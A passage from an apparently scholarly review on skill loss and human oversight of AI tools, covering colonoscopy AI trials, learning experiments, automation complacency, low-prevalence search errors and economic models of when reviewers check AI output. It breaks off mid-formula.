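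Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, offer a milder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Endoscopists using AI might put less effort into watching every frame and more into exposing the whole bowel wall or judging what they find. This is possible, but the letter contains no data, and better exposure of the bowel wall should also have helped on days without AI. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors describe their study as designed to generate hypotheses.

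Sánchez (2026) reaches a similar judgement in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Of the nine main studies he appraised, this study was the only one on skill retention. He grades results from a single study or a before-and-after design as a "signal", one step below a demonstrated effect.

### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a study, planned in advance, in which thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Six of them had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

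The less experienced group found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent afterwards. The difference between the first and last figures is not reliable, since the patients had changed too. The experienced group's figures were 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the endoscopists neither gained nor lost skill.

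The fairest comparison is between the experienced Norwegians and the Poles:

| | Poland | Norway, experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided test | On AI-free days, with AI still in use on other days | After the AI was gone |
| AI use before or during the test | About 3 months, in roughly half of examinations | A whole phase, about 180 examinations each |
| Measure | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, sized by eye |
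| Unaided examinations | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
| Result | 28.4% to 22.4% | 28.3% to 27.2% |
| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.70 (0.55 to 0.90) | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio below 1 means the doctors found less afterwards. The Norwegian interval narrowly excludes a loss as large as the Polish central estimate. The two intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.90, so a loss of two to five percentage points would fit both studies. Pedersen and colleagues sized their trial to detect a change of five points, so it could easily miss a smaller one.

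If AI reduces skill through lack of practice, the Norwegians should have lost more, because they used it far more often, including for every examination in the middle phase. If anything, they lost less. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, occurring while doctors switch between working with and without AI and disappearing some time after the AI is removed. The experienced group's last unaided examinations came, on average, nearly ten months after their first ones, which left time for a bad habit to fade.

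Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have come to rely on the AI. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some endoscopists disliked its alert sound. If they mostly ignored the tool, they were unlikely to lose skill by using it, and we can learn little from the trial about doctors who do depend on one.

The difference may also be partly due to what was measured. Only the Polish rate includes adenomas smaller than 5 millimetres. If endoscopists who are used to AI mainly miss these small adenomas, the Polish rate would fall while the Norwegian rate stayed the same. The number of advanced adenomas found in Poland remained steady, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

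The evidence that the seven less experienced doctors lost no skill is limited. Three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. The group's unaided tests were also about 17 months apart on average, and people early in their careers might have improved over that time anyway. Pedersen and colleagues had no comparison group that trained for the same period without ever using AI, so they could not tell whether AI use had prevented improvement. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues describe, has the same limitation. In that study, detection without AI held steady after the AI was introduced, and those who were better at detection kept improving.

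### People who learn with the AI

Automation may also prevent trainees from acquiring skills in the first place. In colonoscopy, however, the only direct comparison favours doctors who trained with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, examined the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies of six newly trained doctors, three of whom had trained with AI. The AI-trained doctors found adenomas in 35.5 per cent of patients and the others in 30.3 per cent. For sessile lesions, which are flat and easy to miss, the rates were 12.5 and 7.1 per cent.

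Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that frequent alerts during training had taught the first group to look more carefully. Its members did take about a minute longer over each examination, although the examination time was missing for 38 per cent of patients. The explanation is plausible, because doctors can learn from an alert that points at a real polyp, and they still do the looking themselves. But the result is much less certain than a sample of 6,000 patients would make it seem, because it compares only six doctors. Before they had used any AI, the seven less experienced Norwegians already ranged from 22 to 46 per cent on the measure used in their study. With such differences between doctors, two groups of three could easily end up five points apart by chance.

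Experiments on programming and school mathematics provide stronger evidence because the researchers randomly assigned who got the AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill needed to review AI-written code. The assisted group was not reliably faster at the tasks.

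Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener learners. The experiment also covered only one session and one library, and the quiz came immediately afterward, so the results do not show whether the assisted group would have caught up within a week of ordinary work.

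*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and held back the answer, and some without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised marks on the practice problems by 48 per cent and the hint-giving version raised them by 127 per cent. In the exam that followed, which pupils took without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hint-giving version did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

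The two experiments show fairly convincingly that people can complete a task with AI and learn less from it, and that the design of the tool can prevent much of this. They don't show decay, because the programmers did not know the library beforehand and the pupils were still learning the material, so neither group had much skill to lose. The results are more worrying for a firm that hires juniors than the Polish ones are, but they do little to predict what happens to someone who has been programming for fifteen years.

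No study seems to have directly tested whether experienced programmers lose skill after working with AI. Such a study would measure how well they write and debug code without AI, let them work with an AI agent for about a year, and then measure it again. Dissanayake and colleagues compared different programmers in a single session, so their results can't show whether the same programmers' skills changed over time.

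### Surveys of confidence

Following people over time does not show whether they have lost skill unless they are also tested without AI. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21 to 36 people each time. The share using AI daily rose from 52 to 96 per cent. The survey also included four mathematical problems, on which accuracy fell from 95 to 48 per cent.

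That fall runs from the easiest of the four problems to the hardest, not over time, so it does not show a loss of skill. The participants could also consult ChatGPT, so their answers do not show what they could do alone. Much of the rest of the study concerns how confident people felt that a solution was right and that they could prove it. Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the study exploratory.

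Confidence is a poor stand-in for skill in any case. The 30 pilots in the Flight Safety Foundation's report thought their flying was fine.

### Recovery after the tool is withdrawn

The accountants in Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' study had to relearn their work on the job, but nobody timed them. Laboratory research on savings in relearning suggests they should have been quicker than beginners, but very few studies have measured this in real workplaces.

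The last phase of the Norwegian trial comes nearest to measuring recovery. In the months after AI was removed, the endoscopists' average performance was roughly the same as at the start. But a recovery curve would need weekly results from the first day without AI. If the endoscopists were worse for a fortnight and then recovered, the average would largely hide it. The Polish study cannot show recovery either. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and his co-authors write of lower detection "once AI was withdrawn", but the centres switched it off only on certain days and kept using it on the others. They call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. Such a trial could measure both the loss and the recovery if it recorded when each examination took place.

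The table grades each result by how firmly it ties the change in unaided performance to the tool.

| Domain | Exposure | Change in unaided performance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots, hand-flying (Casner and colleagues) | Most of a career in automated cockpits | Mostly sound, worse under pressure; no earlier test | Low |
| Airline pilots, navigation (Casner and colleagues) | The same, with no recent practice by beacon | 15 of 16 made a significant error; no earlier test | Moderate |
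| Airline pilots, fine control (Haslbeck and Hörmann) | Different amounts of recent practice | Less practice went with poorer control | Moderate |
| Experienced endoscopists, Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | 3 months, AI on about half the time | Adenoma detection fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Low to moderate |
| Experienced endoscopists, Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) | About 180 examinations each with AI | No clear change (28.3% to 27.2%) | Moderate that any lasting loss was small |
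| Newly trained endoscopists (Orzeszko and colleagues) | Training with AI | 35.5%, against 30.3% after ordinary training | Low |
| Programmers learning a library (Shen and Tamkin) | One session | Quiz score of 50%, against 67% without AI | High for less learning, no evidence on decay |
| School mathematics (Bastani and colleagues) | Practice sessions with an ordinary chatbot | Exam marks 17% lower | High for less learning, no evidence on decay |

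## How people watch systems that are usually right

The Polish endoscopists may have kept their skill but searched less carefully, since people can stop looking closely long before they lose the ability to do so. Many accounts of oversight assume that people pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable, but the experiments only partly support this.

### Complacency in a flight simulation

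*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. In the study, 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while an automatic routine monitored a set of gauges for faults. When the routine missed a fault, the participant had to notice it.

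*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the method in detail for 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in each ten-minute block. The routine caught 14 of them in every block for some participants, 9 in every block for others, and alternated between 14 and 9 for the rest. If the routine missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault corrected itself.

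The detection rates of the constant-reliability and alternating-reliability groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but they did in each of the other eleven. After 40 minutes, the alternating-reliability group was catching more than 80 per cent of the faults that the routine missed, while the constant-reliability group's detection rate stayed low. Both groups had found faults equally well by hand during practice, so the constant-reliability group knew how to find them. When the researchers switched the routine off for the last 20 minutes, that group improved but still did not catch up.

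However, it made no significant difference whether the constant routine caught 14 faults or 9, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. The subgroups were small and could have hidden a moderate effect. Still, the experiment supports the idea that people watch less when a system's reliability never changes, and only weakly supports the idea that they watch less as reliability rises. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed opinion of a device early on if it behaves the same way each time they use it.

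Participants' other tasks also affected how well they detected faults. Parasuraman and colleagues found that when participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected faults very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. A lawyer who checks drafts between phone calls is like the participants with other tasks, while one who sets aside a quiet morning for checking is closer to those with only the gauges.

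A person's detection rate can fall without more faults getting through. If the routine catches 14 of 16 faults and the person catches 30 per cent of the rest, 1.4 faults per block remain. If the routine catches only 9, the person must catch 80 per cent of the rest to leave the same number. Better automation can make up for a great deal of inattention, as long as the faults it misses are no more serious than before.

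### What experience and training change

Parasuraman and Manzey argue in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. For example, a lawyer who skims an AI tool's draft, or leaves the search to the tool, does not properly examine the evidence that would contradict its output.

They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and training, instructions and working in a team did not prevent it. A firm therefore can't assume that adding a second reviewer or telling everyone to be careful will solve the problem.

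### Why people miss rare errors

People miss rare things even when no machine is helping them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, compared common and rare targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent, the share of targets that people missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too. In routine mammography, only about 0.3 per cent of cases are positive.

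Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, separates two reasons for a miss. The reviewer may be unable to tell faulty drafts from sound ones, or she may demand more evidence before she calls a draft faulty. Suppose each contract gives her some feeling of suspicion, which varies around an average of 0 for sound contracts and s for faulty ones. Both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so s measures her sensitivity. She queries a contract when her suspicion exceeds a threshold k. If a share p of contracts is faulty, and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, she makes the fewest mistakes with

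k = s/2 + ln((1−p)/p) / s

When faults become rarer, the second term grows and so does the threshold. For a lawyer with a sensitivity of 2 who checks 1,000 contracts, 50 of them faulty, the results are:

| | Threshold suited to 50% faulty | Threshold suited to 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty contracts caught | 42 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| Sound contracts queried | 151 of 950 | 6 of 950 |
| Total mistakes | 159 | 40 |

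Her detection rate falls from 84 to 32 per cent although she has lost no skill, and she makes far fewer mistakes in total. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a fault than to query a sound contract. If it is 19 times as bad, the lower threshold is the right one even when only 5 per cent of contracts are faulty.

Experiments fit this account well. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "absent", a shift of 1.80 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true effect is probably somewhat smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, and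 Caruso and colleagues could analyse fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible results.

People also stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some tasks they get so used to pressing the key for "absent" that they press it too quickly. This seems much like the approval fatigue of people who supervise AI agents.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare the targets were. Many reviewers of AI output seldom find out whether a draft they approved was sound, so laboratory results may overstate the shift among them. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and began to count milder cases as targets. A lawyer who rarely sees a serious error might likewise start to query harmless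 wording.

A particular error can also be rarer than the overall error rate suggests. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports an analysis of about 200 million trials from a baggage-screening game, in which players gave low priority to items that hardly ever appeared. Cancer may show up in 1 mammogram out of 100, and any one sign of it perhaps ten times less often. Similarly, an AI that makes some mistake in 5 per cent of contracts may leave out the liability cap in only one of a thousand.

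In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a researcher suggests that rarity may explain about half of the cancers that radiologists miss in screening, and that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over this effect. Wolfe and others later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that increased detection was short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

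The bursts create a problem for Kasneci and Kasneci's proposal to test reviewers with seeded errors. If a firm plants 50 errors in a batch that would normally contain 5, its reviewers may lower their threshold for flagging an error and catch a larger share than they do in an ordinary week. To measure ordinary performance, the firm would have to plant few errors and collect results for a long time.

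All these experiments concern things that people can see. A clause missing from a contract isn't visible, so the size of the effect may differ between contracts and luggage. But the effect occurs because people adjust to how often they expect to find something, which doesn't seem specific to images. Even a lawyer with no particular trust in the AI may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors as they become rarer.

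### When the advice comes from an AI

Dell'Acqua tested the effect of reliability more directly in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He asked 181 professional recruiters to assess CVs and gave some of them a better AI adviser than others. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the CVs and accepted its recommendations more readily. They judged the applicants less accurately than recruiters with the worse AI, because their inattention outweighed the benefit of the better tool.

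In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms while showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
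| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

This result qualifies the finding that experts and novices both show automation bias. The most experienced radiologists did show it, but they resisted a wrong suggestion more than twice as often as the least experienced. Someone who is sure of her own reading can weigh it against the machine's. So a loss of skill may increase automation bias as well as make errors harder to recognise, an effect left out of models that treat attention and skill as separate. However, nearly a quarter of the supposed AI's suggestions were wrong, which made it much less reliable than the systems that worry people most.

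Language models produce more text for reviewers to check and give them more reasons to trust it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Experienced developers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed the automatic tests. These studies identify shortcuts people take, but they provide little evidence on whether people take more of them as the models improve.

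Mitchell and colleagues also point to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. People agree with an AI more often if they see its decision before forming their own. The order of work could therefore matter as much as the time a reviewer spends. A lawyer who lists the protections a client needs before opening the draft is more likely to notice if one is missing.

### Approvals and interruptions in software development

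Nobody plants errors in ordinary work, so researchers have to infer the quality of review from records, and software teams keep good ones. A developer submits a change as a pull request, a colleague reviews it, and the team merges it into the program. If the change turns out to be bad, the team can revert it.

He and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the number of pull requests per developer had doubled while merge and revert rates stayed flat. On the favourable reading, developers produced twice as much code of the same quality and reviewers kept up. But a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem. Suppose the AI writes slightly worse code, reviewers catch slightly less of it, and teams notice fewer faults afterwards. With invented numbers:

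| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty | 50 (5%) | 120 (6%) |
| Faults caught in review | 30 (60%) | 60 (50%) |
| Merge rate | 97% | 97% |
| Faulty changes merged | 20 | 60 |
| Later reverted | 10 | 20 |
| Revert rate among merged changes | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Faults still in the program | 10 | 40 |

The merge and revert rates stay the same while the number of undetected faults quadruples. Flat rates therefore can't rule out that review got worse in the teams that He and colleagues studied, but this doesn't show that it did.

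In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without asking for approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users.

Complacency alone should have led these users to interrupt less. They may have stopped approving every trivial step and started watching for the moments that mattered, which would be better supervision than approving each one. They may also have interrupted more because they had turned approvals off and could no longer stop the agent by refusing an action. Experienced users may set harder tasks, in which the agent goes wrong more often. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up before they had much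 experience with it.

Better-targeted supervision seems plausible for errors that users can see while the agent is working, but less so for faults that stay hidden until later. An interruption shows that the user noticed something, or at least wanted something different, but the errors she overlooked do not appear in the record.

### How much monitoring is enough

Moray and Inagaki's *Attention and complacency* (2000) raises an objection to all this evidence. Someone with several tasks has to divide her time between them, and she should look less often at whatever seldom goes wrong. Even if she divides her time perfectly, some faults will occur while she is looking elsewhere, so a missed fault does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher would have to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often.

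In Parasuraman and colleagues' simulation, each gauge fault lasted ten seconds. A participant who recognised every fault she saw would catch 80 per cent of faults by glancing at the gauges every 12.5 seconds, and a third by glancing every 30 seconds. The right interval depends on how much her performance on the joystick and fuel tasks suffers when she looks more often. The researchers had told participants to focus on those two tasks, but also that the routine was imperfect and needed their supervision. Some of the apparent complacency may therefore have been participants following instructions.

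*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the objection by calculating the best pattern of looking in a simulation of this type and comparing it with earlier data. In the model, the best pattern is the same however reliable the automation is. People with constant, highly reliable automation used a less efficient pattern, so they monitored worse than they should have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient. These conclusions depend on the penalties that the modellers assigned to looking and to missing a fault.

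The original experiment provides good evidence against the idea that the constant-reliability group divided its attention perfectly. Participants with alternating reliability had the same tasks and instructions and caught many more faults, yet the two groups did not differ significantly on the joystick and fuel tasks. The constant-reliability group could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse on the other tasks. With 24 participants, the experiment could have missed a small decline on those tasks, but that decline would have to be weighed against a large gain in detection. The constant-reliability group's incomplete recovery is further evidence, because its members had 20 minutes to adjust after the routine stopped working altogether.

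Skimming can be sensible for people who review AI output, and formal models of the choice to check try to calculate when. But to choose sensibly, a reviewer must know how often the AI is wrong, and she learns this mostly from the errors she catches. Suppose a lawyer reads every draft an AI writes, and 5 per cent of them contain an error. With a detection rate of 80 per cent, she would put the error rate at 4 per cent. If her detection rate falls to 20 per cent, she would put the error rate at 1 per cent and conclude that she can safely check less. She could then check as often as a 1 per cent error rate warrants, which is much too seldom for the real rate of 5 per cent.

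## When checking an accurate system is worth the effort

How much checking an error rate warrants depends on c, what a check costs the reviewer, and L, what she loses if an error gets past her. If the lawyer approves a draft unread, she expects to lose eL, where e is the AI's error rate. If she reads it, she pays c and still misses a share 1 − d of the errors, where d is her detection rate, so she expects to lose c + e(1−d)L. Reading is the better choice when

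e × d × L > c

Suppose a reviewer checks contracts drafted by an AI. Reading a draft costs her $10 in time (c), a missed error would cost her $2,000 (L), and she catches 80 per cent of errors (d). If the AI gets 5 per cent of contracts wrong, each $10 check saves her $80 on average. Once the error rate falls below c/(dL), here 0.625 per cent, checking costs more than it saves and she stops.

| AI error rate | Does she read the drafts? | Errors reaching clients per 10,000 contracts |
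|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 100 |
| 0.7% | Yes | 14 |
| 0.6% | No | 60 |
| 0.1% | No | 10 |

When the AI's error rate falls from 0.7 to 0.6 per cent, four times as many errors reach clients because nobody reads the drafts any more. The error rate has to fall to 0.14 per cent before clients are as safe as they were at 0.7. Still, unread drafts at 0.6 per cent do less harm than carefully read drafts at 5 per cent, so clients are not necessarily worse off than they were with the older AI, even if the reviewer stops checking.

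L is the lawyer's own loss, such as a missed promotion or a damaged reputation. The client's loss may be far larger. If a missing liability cap would cost $200,000 and the lawyer had to bear all of it, she would keep reading until the AI erred in fewer than one contract in 16,000. At error rates between one in 16,000 and one in 160 (0.625 per cent), it is in her interest to skip a check that her client would want.

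*Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (Iyidogan and Ozkes, 2025) models firms whose AI agents buy answers from language models and resell them. The firms can pay to check the answers, and a customer who receives a false one leaves for good. If the firms don't value future business, they check nothing. They check more when a larger share of customers would be badly hurt by a false answer. In one numerical example, however, once these customers make up about a quarter of the market, firms switch to a more expensive and more accurate model, which leaves fewer false answers to catch.

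A reviewer also has to act on her own estimate of the error rate, which may be wrong. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers who misjudge an AI's capability adjust their effort, and how this affects whether a better AI improves the joint result. The rule also treats d as fixed, although d may fall as the reviewer loses practice.

### Attention as a cost

The lawyer doesn't simply read a draft or leave it unread. She can skim it, or spend an afternoon on it. Rational inattention, a theory that began with the economist Christopher Sims, treats attention as something people buy until more of it costs more than it is worth. The usual measure of what they buy is the reduction in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a draft that is faulty with probability e, the entropy is

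−e ln e − (1−e) ln(1−e)

This is 0.69 if half the drafts are faulty, 0.20 if 5 per cent are, and 0.03 if 0.5 per cent are. When the AI is good, the lawyer is already nearly sure the draft is sound, so she has little left to learn.

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, apply this theory to people who work with a machine. A formula in Boyacı and colleagues' proofs gives the point at which a person stops looking altogether. If a right decision is worth 1 to her and each unit of information costs λ, she approves every draft unread when

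e ≤ 1 / (1 + exp(1/λ))

With λ = 0.25, that point is an error rate of 1.8 per cent. Above it, she reads just closely enough that each draft she approves has a 1.8 per cent chance of being faulty. If approving a faulty draft and rejecting a sound one are equally bad, the results are:

| AI error rate | Errors she catches | Her wrong decisions, of both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 65% | 1.8% |
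| 2% | 10% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 0% | 1.0% |

As the AI's error rate falls from 10 to 2 per cent, her decisions get no better, because she uses the whole improvement to save effort. That is reasonable for her, but it would disappoint a firm that bought the better AI to reduce mistakes.

Boyacı and colleagues mainly study what happens when a machine gives a person some information without any effort on her part and she then decides how much more to gather. They find that the machine improves her overall accuracy but changes which mistakes she makes and how hard she works, and she may work harder than she would without it. For example, someone who would approve a draft unread if she put the risk of an error at 1 per cent might read it if the machine raised her estimate to 20 per cent.

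That reassuring result holds for decisions with two possible states of the world, such as a draft that is either sound or faulty. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) prove that advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision when there are two states, whatever the choices and stakes, but can lower it when there are three. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Treatment has a value of 3 for the 10 per cent of patients who are severely ill, 1 for the 30 per cent who are mildly ill, and −3 for the other 60 per cent, who cannot tolerate it.

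Suppose an AI identifies every severe case without error. With Chen and colleagues' figures, the results for 1,000 patients are:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients treated | 86 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Mildly ill patients treated | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Patients harmed by treatment | 9 of 600 | 0 of 600 |
| Total value of treatment | 364 | 300 |
| Cost of the doctor's investigations | 244 | 0 |

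Without the AI, the doctor investigates because she might find a severe case, and she finds many mild ones along the way. Once the AI has identified the severe cases, the remaining patients have at most a mild illness, which is not worth the effort of looking for. She stops investigating, and the mildly ill go untreated. The flawless AI has therefore made her decisions worse, but she is better off because the effort she saves far outweighs the treatment her patients lose.

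With four states, advice can also shift attention from a very important distinction to a less important one. Chen and colleagues show that whenever advice can do harm, it can be made steadily more informative in a way that first worsens decisions and then improves them.

Contracts can go wrong in many ways, so the case with several states is closer to the lawyer's work. An AI that reliably catches wrong dates and names might remove her reason to read closely, and she would then not notice a missing clause. The proof shows that this can happen to a person who reasons perfectly about the effort of checking, but it does not show how often it happens.

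### Why similar workers choose different workflows

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand or give it to the AI, with or without checking the result. If she finds an error, she redoes the task, so finding an error is useful only when redoing the task is worth the effort. Her employer cares more than she does about success and less about her effort.

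Workers differ in how much effort the task takes by hand and in verification ability, which determines how many errors a given effort uncovers. In the settings that Huang and colleagues use for illustration, a worker alone gets 75 per cent of tasks right and the AI gets 65 per cent right. For four workers, the model gives:

| Worker | Cost of a task by hand | Verification ability | Best choice for her | AI errors caught | Finished tasks that are right |
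|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.27 | By hand | – | 75% |
| B | 1.2 | 0.28 | AI, with checks | 26% | 72% |
| C | 1.2 | 2.00 | AI, with checks | 72% | 84% |
| D | 1.5 | 0.15 | AI, unchecked | 0% | 65% |

A and B are almost identical, but B is just good enough at checking that the effort the AI saves her outweighs the losses from failures. She therefore delegates all her work to it, and her finished work gets worse. C, who checks well, does much better with the AI than she could alone. Huang and colleagues call this pattern verification amplification, because the AI widens the gap between good and poor checkers, even though none of these workers is careless or mistaken about the AI.

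A more accurate AI can make the problem worse. If its accuracy rises from 65 to 70 per cent, a worker as fast as A who cannot check at all will switch from working by hand to using the AI unchecked. Her success rate then falls from 75 to 70 per cent.

Workers jump from delegating nothing to delegating everything because Huang and colleagues assume that each extra task handed over brings the worker the same gain. In their alternative version, the gain shrinks with each extra task, so some workers delegate only part of their work and the change is gradual. Poor checkers still delegate more than is best for the employer, so that result depends less on the assumption than the sharp threshold does.

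Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's quantities from data on clinicians reading medical images. One clinician got every diagnosis right in 17 of 38 cases alone and in 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone did so in 14. The clinician spent about a third less time per case with the AI. Under the model, these results imply that the clinician caught 9 per cent of the AI's errors, but that estimate rests on a difference of one case. Huang and colleagues offer it as an illustration of the method, and it shouldn't be read as a test.

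### Paying people to stay vigilant

An employer can try to increase the reviewer's stake by paying for results. Suppose a law firm pays the lawyer a bonus for every contract that turns out to be sound. Reading a draft raises her chance of earning the bonus by only e × d, so reading is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least c/(ed).

| AI error rate | Smallest bonus per sound contract | Value of a check to a firm that loses $200,000 per missed error |
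|---|---|---|
| 5% | $250 | $8,000 |
| 1% | $1,250 | $1,600 |
| 0.1% | $12,500 | $160 |

At an error rate of 0.1 per cent, a check costs $10 of the lawyer's time and is worth $160 to the firm, but the firm would have to offer $12,500 per contract to get the lawyer to do it. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of sustaining any human effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

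The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes three ways a rational firm might respond. The firm could delay adopting the AI, drop oversight and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

The bonus becomes so large because the firm pays it on nearly every contract, mostly for the AI's good work. If the firm could see whether the lawyer had read a draft properly, it could pay her $10 for doing so. Rewards for visible checking increase checking in Huang and colleagues' model. In an office, though, a manager can easily see how long the lawyer had a document open but can hardly tell whether she was thinking about it.

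The firm can get round this by planting errors. If it hides an error in 5 per cent of contracts and pays her $250 for each one she finds, she has reason to read everything, and the firm pays an average of $10 per contract however good the AI is. This works only if she can't tell planted errors from real ones and looks equally hard for both.

The option of a less reliable AI has been a serious proposal since at least 2020. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider an organisation that wants to find the best option, such as the best job applicant. The AI finds it with probability E. A hiring manager finds her own favourite with a probability that depends on her effort, and her favourite is worth a fraction α of the best one to the organisation. If the AI has the final say, her work matters only when the AI fails, so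 she puts in less effort as E rises. In the simplest version her effort is 1 − E, and the organisation gets

E + α(1−E)²

as a share of what the best option is worth. With α = 0.8, it gets 0.80 without an AI and only 0.69 with one that succeeds 37.5 per cent of the time. The AI has to succeed more than 75 per cent of the time before the organisation is better off than it was with the manager alone. Athey and colleagues even find cases for an "antagonistic" AI that is biased towards options the manager dislikes. If she has the final say, she works harder to avoid having to fall back on its recommendation.

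These numbers probably overstate the case for a worse AI. Without an AI, the manager in this version works so hard that she always finds her favourite, so a better AI can reduce her effort a great deal. Athey and colleagues also prove that if effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, the organisation always prefers a better AI. Similarly, the clients of the lawyer's firm would be safer with an AI that errs in 0.7 per cent of contracts than with one that errs in 0.6 per cent, but safest with one that errs in 0.1 per cent.

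Dell'Acqua found that recruiters did better with a worse AI, which supports the basic idea, but that result came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. If inexperienced people gain little from a worse AI, a firm whose staff have already lost much of their skill may gain little from it too.

### Review under a growing queue

When drafts pile up, every hour the lawyer spends on one delays the others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, include this delay among the downsides of checking. In their model, tasks arrive at random and one team handles them. The reviewer glances at an AI draft for signs of trouble, such as vague citations, and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. After r hours of review, the probability that an error remains is multiplied by exp(−κr), where κ is her verification skill.

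Let K be the loss from an error that escapes and θ the cost that an hour of her time imposes on the rest of the queue. She reviews a draft only if

π > θ / (κK)

and then spends

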